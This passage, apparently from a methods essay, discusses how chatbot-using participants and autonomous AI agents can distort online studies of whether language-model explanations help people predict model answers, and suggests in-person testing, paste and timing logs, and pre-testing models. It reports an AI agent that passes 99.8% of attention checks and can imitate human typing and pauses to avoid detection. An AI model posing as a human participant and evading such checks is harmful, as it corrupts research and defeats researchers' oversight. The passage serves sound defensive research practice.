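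These estimates are three years old. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) has since described an AI agent that completed surveys without a person copying the questions and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The result does not show how many answers in real studies come from such agents.

Neither the summaries nor the surveys were simulation experiments, where the effect would depend on the task. Experiments on language models' explanations of their own answers are probably the most vulnerable, since the whole task is text. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations improved model judges' scores by about 7 to 13 points, if skipped questions count as coin tosses, and people's scores by two. If a fifth of the participants in a similar online study had passed off a chatbot's predictions as their own, the measured gain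 would have been 3 to 4 points. Participants could also shrink the gain by putting the follow-up question to the model they were supposed to predict, because they would then score highly with or without an explanation. Hong and Roth's participants were volunteers and had no financial reason to do either.

A bonus for accuracy makes the problem worse, because it rewards people for using a chatbot that predicts better than they do. Testing people in person, as Hase and Bansal did, largely prevents this but limits the sample. Online, researchers can record pasted text and the time spent on each item, though an AI agent can imitate human typing and pauses. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can also test a few language models with and without the explanations. If the explanations don't improve the models' predictions, participants who use chatbots will only dilute the effect. If the explanations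 help the models much more than they are likely to help people, even a few chatbot users could make the explanations look helpful.
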